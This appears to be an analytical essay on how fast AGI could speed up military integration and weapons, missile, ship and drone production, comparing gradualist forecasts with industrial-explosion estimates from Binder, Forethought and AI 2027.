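AGI could be integrated fastest where sensors, weapons and data links already work together. For example, an air force whose aircraft already receive targets over a secure network could replace the software that selects those targets without modifying the aircraft. It would still have to test the new software and retrain some staff, which might take months.

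Russia's defeat at Tannenberg in 1914 shows how a lack of basic equipment could limit an army's use of AGI. According to Ding and Dafoe, one of the two main Russian armies there had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians also did not know how to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans had access to their marching orders. An AGI at Russian headquarters could have invented a better cipher and a better plan, but it could not have sent the plan quickly to units that had no telephone or radio.

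Most modern forces fall between these cases. An army might have 100 brigades, 40 of them with modern data links. Those 40 could install the new software within weeks of it passing its tests. The other 60 would first need new radios and computers in their vehicles. If a team of technicians takes two months to refit a brigade and the army has six teams, refitting all 60 would take 20 months. AGI could guide less experienced technicians through the work, and if that allowed the army to form 12 teams, it would take ten months.

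Wang and colleagues note that more autonomous machines might rely less on a constant flow of data, which would also make them harder to jam. But running the AI on the drone itself, instead of over a data link, would require a powerful enough computer in each drone, and an army can't install radios or computers faster than factories deliver them.

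## How fast weapons could be produced with AGI

A company that gets a better missile design from AGI still has to order molds and cutting machines for the new parts, find suppliers for the rocket motor and guidance system, and assemble the first batch. It must then test-fire some of the missiles and ship the rest to the units that will use them. Gradualists argue that this work takes years, no matter how quickly AGI produces the design.

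The scarcest part limits how many missiles a company can make. If suppliers can make 900 guidance systems a year but only 600 rocket motors, the company can finish only 600 missiles a year, even if AGI doubles the speed of final assembly. If AGI found a way to cast the motors twice as fast, the company could finish 900 missiles a year, because guidance systems would then be the scarcest part.

### Production times today

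Major American weapons programs take more than a decade to deliver a first usable capability. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the 43 programs that had reached this point took an average of 132 months from the start of the program. Another 17 that had not yet reached it were expected to take an average of 149 months. A first usable capability means that some units have the weapon in its minimum useful form, so equipping a large force takes longer.

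At the 132-month average, a program that began when AGI arrived at the end of 2029 would deliver at the end of 2040. It would have to take 45 percent less time to deliver by the end of 2035, and 73 percent less to deliver by the end of 2032. AGI could also speed up programs already under way. A program that began at the end of 2024 would deliver at the end of 2035 at the average pace, and AGI would only need to shorten its later stages to bring that date forward.

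Much of the delay comes from work that AGI could do. Program officials told GAO that immature technology, software faults and poor test results had delayed their programs. Much of a new ground control system for GPS satellites is software, yet the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended canceling it after more than 13 years and $7 billion. Even programs on the Pentagon's fast track, which are supposed to finish in five years, often start too early. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered the track with immature technologies. The Navy's program for an air-launched hypersonic anti-ship missile left the track ahead of schedule without delivering a usable weapon.

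Warships are hard both to design and to build. The Navy cut its Constellation-class frigate program from 20 ships to two after more than five years of development, because the design kept changing. AGI could probably have found many of the design conflicts before construction began. The first Columbia-class submarine is already under construction and is at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date.

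Factories can increase production of an existing munition sooner than they can deliver a new weapon. Epoch AI estimates that American and European production of artillery shells was flat before the war in Ukraine and then grew 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, production rises tenfold in a little over four years. Missile production would probably grow more slowly, because a missile has more specialized parts than a shell. Slow replacement matters less in a war if a state has already stored many missiles, but governments keep many of those figures secret.

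Cheap drones are much quicker to produce. Production of small piloted attack drones began in what Epoch AI calls artisan workshops, without traditional factories, and grew to more than two million a year.

### Assumptions that depend on AGI coming late

Forecasts based on these times usually assume that skilled people will stay scarce. Officials from most programs told GAO that they had trouble with their acquisition workforce. AGI would end the shortage of engineers, schedulers and cost analysts once the government had enough computing power to run it. It could not weld a hull, but it could watch a new welder through a camera and point out mistakes in each seam, so shipyards could hire people they would now turn away.

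In the conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill treat this kind of AI-directed human labor as the first of three phases of very fast industrial growth. This phase does not need many robots. If a factory runs its machines 40 hours a week, an AGI that recruited and trained enough people to run them around the clock could raise output about fourfold with no new machines. The suppliers would have to keep up, and the machines would wear out sooner.

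Another assumption is that factories will expand at their past peacetime rates. Production of robotic arms doubles about every eight years, but that is the pace of a mature market with steady demand. Epoch AI estimates that American fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilization and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. At the wartime rate, production doubled about every eight months, without the help of computers.

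A government can also make more weapons without growing the economy. If it raised arms production from 1 percent to 20 percent of the same industrial output, it could make 20 times as many weapons, to the extent that factories could switch. The growth rate of the whole economy is therefore a poor predictor of how fast production of a particular weapon could grow.

Finally, forecasts based on current programs assume that armed forces will keep building today's weapons. In its scenario, the AI Futures Project suggests undersea drones that would find and follow enemy nuclear submarines, ready to attack all at once, and guesses that a few thousand might be enough. Nobody knows whether such drones would work, and finding out would take trials at sea. The portfolio GAO reviews already includes uncrewed ships and an extra-large uncrewed submarine, so removing the crew does not by itself make a program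 quick. But AGI could choose designs that existing factories can easily make, which might matter more than how well each one performs.

Someone who expects AGI in the 2050s can reasonably make all three assumptions about the 2030s, but each needs a new justification if AGI arrives at the end of 2029.

### What early AGI would still lack

Machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, would be among the first things to run short. A state needs more of them to build more robots and missiles, and making them requires existing machine tools. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, expects an enormous robot boom but writes in AI Frontiers that machine tools would be scarce at its start.

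Explosives and rocket propellant come from chemical plants, which need special equipment and safe distances between buildings. AGI could quickly design a plant and prepare its paperwork, but workers would still have to build it. The American synthetic rubber industry is a useful precedent. It took four years to build from almost nothing during the Second World War, even with great urgency and ample government money.

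Electricity generation grows slowly because power stations and grids are already so large. Binder estimates that after AGI arrives, generation would double in about four years and double again in another two. If AGI arrived at the end of 2029, generation would double by about the end of 2033 and quadruple by about the end of 2035. A weapons plant could get power sooner if the government took it from other users, but data centers running AGI would need it too.

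Minerals matter less to Binder's overall growth rate, because mining makes up about 1 percent of output and even large increases in its cost would barely slow the economy. This is a good argument about an economy that can buy from everywhere, but it is weaker for a state at war, which might depend on its enemy for the metals in its motors and magnets even if it has plenty of iron and copper.

Shipyards have the clearest physical limit, because a large ship occupies a dock while workers assemble it. If each ship takes three years in dock, a yard with two docks launches two ships every three years. If AGI cut the time to two years, the yard would launch one a year. To launch ten a year, it would need 18 more docks, or a kind of ship that could be built elsewhere.

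### The robots a state would start with

Robots could do some of this work, but few will be able to if AGI arrives early. Factories worldwide had a record five million industrial robots in 2025, up 9 percent in a year, according to the International Federation of Robotics release *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At that rate, the number would reach about seven million by the end of 2029.

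Most of those machines are poor substitutes for a worker. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes most robots in Chinese factories as fixed machines with a single purpose, such as sorting or inspecting parts. AGI could reprogram a welding arm within hours, but an arm bolted to the floor of a car plant still could not lay cable at a power station.

Humanoid robots would be more flexible, but Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers made only about 16,000 in 2025. Each one needs 20 to 40 reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into a slow, strong movement at a joint. The world's current supply of the scarcest types could equip about 500,000 humanoids a year if nobody else bought any.

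Epoch AI also estimated how many humanoid robots could be produced if demand for capable robots exploded at the end of 2027. It considers 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. The estimate assumes that people manage the expansion and leaves out robots that help build more robots. If demand instead exploded when AGI arrived at the end of 2029, the same three years would run to the end of 2032, and suppliers would have had two more years to grow.

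China would start far ahead in industrial robots. Its factories installed 354,000 in 2025, while American factories installed about 38,500, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) puts China's total stock at around two million, roughly 4.5 times that of Japan, the next largest.

### The case for an industrial explosion

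People who expect much faster production are usually thinking of an industrial explosion, in which machines build more machines and output keeps doubling. In the second of Davidson and MacAskill's phases, "autonomous replicators" copy themselves without human labor, about once a year by Forethought's estimate. The third phase is atomically precise manufacturing, which would assemble products atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for doubling every week and the limits natural resources would set. At that pace, output would rise a hundredfold in less than seven weeks, but atomically precise manufacturing needs inventions that expert-level AGI doesn't guarantee.

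Binder's estimate in AI Frontiers assumes no new technology. He starts from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, and the buildings and equipment each one holds. He then adds the robots and chips needed to replace the workers. If the economy put all its output into expanding all of this in the right proportions, it would double roughly every year. Allowing for construction time, it would double in well under two years.

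The result is so much faster than today's growth because people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. More factories would be of little use without workers to run them, but if factories could also make robots to do the work, it would be profitable to invest far more. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of labor that costs $30 an hour. An economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months.

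Some work might still need people, but Binder doesn't think that would stop the growth soon. If people had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This works if they can learn the remaining task and live near where it's done. Some former accountants, for example, might not be able to learn to handle a particular explosive safely.

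The calculation describes an economy that has already automated, and Binder expects slower growth at first. He thinks total output would take several years to double while robot production rose from almost nothing to tens of millions of units. Industry tables also don't show some shortages that matter for weapons. A factory that makes the only suitable chemical for a rocket motor accounts for a tiny share of national output, but missile production stops without that chemical.

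The AI Futures Project makes bolder assumptions in *AI 2027*. In its scenario, companies convert factories to robot production about five times faster than in the past, which the project calls a reasonable guess if a million superintelligences direct the work. Epoch AI finds that an American car plant can now switch products in six to ten months. At five times that speed, the switch would take five to nine weeks. Planning time could shrink that much, but the new equipment would also have to arrive within those weeks.

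The scenario supports its later growth rate by comparing a factory's weight with the weight of what it produces. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes about 750,000 cars a year at roughly two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. The scenario estimates that the factory itself weighs well under a million tons, based on the weight of the Empire State Building. The factory therefore produces more than its own weight every year, so perhaps a factory that made factory parts could copy itself in less than a year.

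But the Shanghai factory buys steel, chips, batteries and many finished parts from other companies. To copy the whole system, the robots would have to copy the steel mills and chip plants too. Binder's tables include those suppliers, so his longer doubling time is the better estimate. The scenario's notes cover part of this problem by having the early robot economy depend on human mines and on goods from the human economy.

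*AI 2027* also assumes more capable AI than Binder's estimate does. Before the robot boom begins, its leading company already has 300,000 superhuman researchers working at 60 times human speed. Binder's estimate requires only expert-level AGI, so a reader who grants that would need a further argument to accept the scenario's estimate.

### How many doublings are enough

Increasing production a hundredfold takes about 6.6 doublings, which is 6.6 years if output doubles every 12 months, 3.3 years if it doubles every six, and 1.7 years if it doubles every three. Setting up the first new production line takes additional time. Converting an American car plant takes less than a year, while building a new factory takes six to nine months at the fastest in China and two years or more in most Western countries.

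The table shows what output would be as a multiple of its level at the end of 2029. It assumes one year for setup, so growth begins at the end of 2030.

| Doubling time | Where a similar rate appears | End of 2032 | End of 2035 | Hundredfold reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | Western artillery shells after 2022 | 3 times | 14 times | 2039 |
| 12 months | Binder's automated economy | 4 times | 32 times | 2037 |
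| 8 months | American fighters in the Second World War | 8 times | 170 times | 2035 |
| 6 months | Humanoid robots, from a tiny base | 16 times | 1,000 times | 2034 |
| 3 months | Economic growth about 80 times today's | 256 times | 1 million times | 2032 |

The size of the last figure for 2035 is a reason to doubt that production could double every three months for five years. Shortages of materials and electricity would slow growth long before then. If setting up took two years instead of one, every date in the last column would be a year later, and a three-month doubling time would no longer give a hundredfold rise by 2032.

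A state may not need a hundredfold rise. Suppose it has 3,000 long-range missiles at the end of 2029, makes 1,000 a year, and could win a war over an island if it had 10,000. With no growth in production, it would have 10,000 at the end of 2036. The next table gives the date for different doubling times of production, again assuming that production stays unchanged for the first year. The second row supposes that the state would need 50,000 missiles to win.

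| Missiles needed | Doubles every 24 months | Every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | March 2034 | May 2033 | August 2032 | January 2032 |
| 50,000 | March 2039 | January 2036 | January 2034 | October 2032 |

If 10,000 missiles were enough, the balance would change before the end of 2035 even if production doubled only every 24 months. If the war took 50,000, doubling every 12 months would leave the state just short by then. To have enough by the end of 2032, the state would need production to double about every nine months in the first case and about every three months in the second. A gradualist can therefore accept fairly fast industrial growth and still expect little change by 2032, but to expect the same for 2035, they have to argue that the gap in weapons is large or that growth will stay close to its past rate.

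These dates assume that the rival does nothing. If it built interceptors at the same pace, the number of missiles needed would keep rising. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start gives four times the production. A six-month head start gives 1.4 times. But under the square law that the RAND team used for air battles, a side with 1.4 times as many aircraft of equal quality has twice the fighting strength.

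A head start in AGI may also fail to make up for a smaller industry. American factories installed about a ninth as many robots as Chinese factories in 2025. If each country's installations doubled every year once they started growing, American installations would have to start growing 3.2 years before China's to match them. Davidson and MacAskill discuss a related possibility, that an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance first.

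### Large numbers of drones without AGI

Most of this does not apply to Lacey's claim in Small Wars Journal that American industry could make hundreds of millions of drones without AGI. He bases the claim on Ukraine, which he says makes eight million drones a year and aims to double its output within a year.

Lacey's figure of eight million drones is uncertain. It is half of the 16 million drones, including civilian ones, that Epoch AI estimates the whole world made in 2025, and about four times the roughly two million attack drones a year that Epoch AI gives for the wartime boom. Production may have grown a lot since then, but Lacey does not say whether he means drones that Ukraine's factories delivered or drones they could make with enough money and parts.

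His conclusion does not depend much on the exact number. Scaled up to an economy 125 times as large as Ukraine's, eight million drones a year becomes a billion, and two million becomes 250 million. The scaling is the weaker step, because Ukraine has bought many of its drone parts from China, and the United States could not rely on those suppliers in a war against China. The larger economy also doesn't have 125 times as many idle workshops that can wind motors or make batteries.

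Epoch AI's growth estimates are more cautious. World drone production has been doubling about every 33 months, and at that rate it would reach about 44 million a year in 2029. Epoch AI expects production of established kinds of robot to double every 10 to 16 months after a sudden rise in demand. Three years of growth at those rates would raise drone production to between 210 and 530 million a year by the end of 2032. This estimate covers the whole world and assumes human managers, so Lacey's figure for the United States alone is high for 2032. Still, very large numbers of cheap drones look possible well before 2035, with or without AGI.

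### Matching the forecast to the weapon

The time it takes to build a warship is a poor guide to how fast drones can be produced. The frigate program spent more than five years on a design that yielded two ships, while Ukrainian workshops could change a drone's parts without stopping production. Someone who applies GAO's 11-year average to every weapon would miss a shift in the military balance caused by cheap machines and missiles.

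Drone output is an equally poor predictor of whether a country can win a war across an ocean. A small drone with a range of 20 kilometers can't threaten a coast 2,000 kilometers away until a ship or aircraft has carried it most of the distance, and the defender will try to sink the ship or shoot down the aircraft. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a few spies avoid this problem by smuggling in large numbers of drones and launching them at data centers and bases from a few kilometers away. Smuggling might work for a surprise attack, but it would not supply an army for months.

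AGI could also design drones with a longer range, though they would cost more. If each one took 50 times the materials and labor of a small drone, the resources for 100 million small drones could make two million long-range ones, as long as the same factories and parts worked for both. Two million might be enough to sink a fleet or shut down airfields. An attacker would still have to land soldiers, vehicles and fuel to hold an island, and keep bringing more.

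Those needs favor the defender. A defender whose drones could reach the landing beaches would not have to move them across an ocean, so a boom in cheap drones might shift the balance in its favor. An attacker would need transport ships to benefit from the same boom. If it did not already have them, how soon it could win the war would depend on how fast its shipyards could build them.
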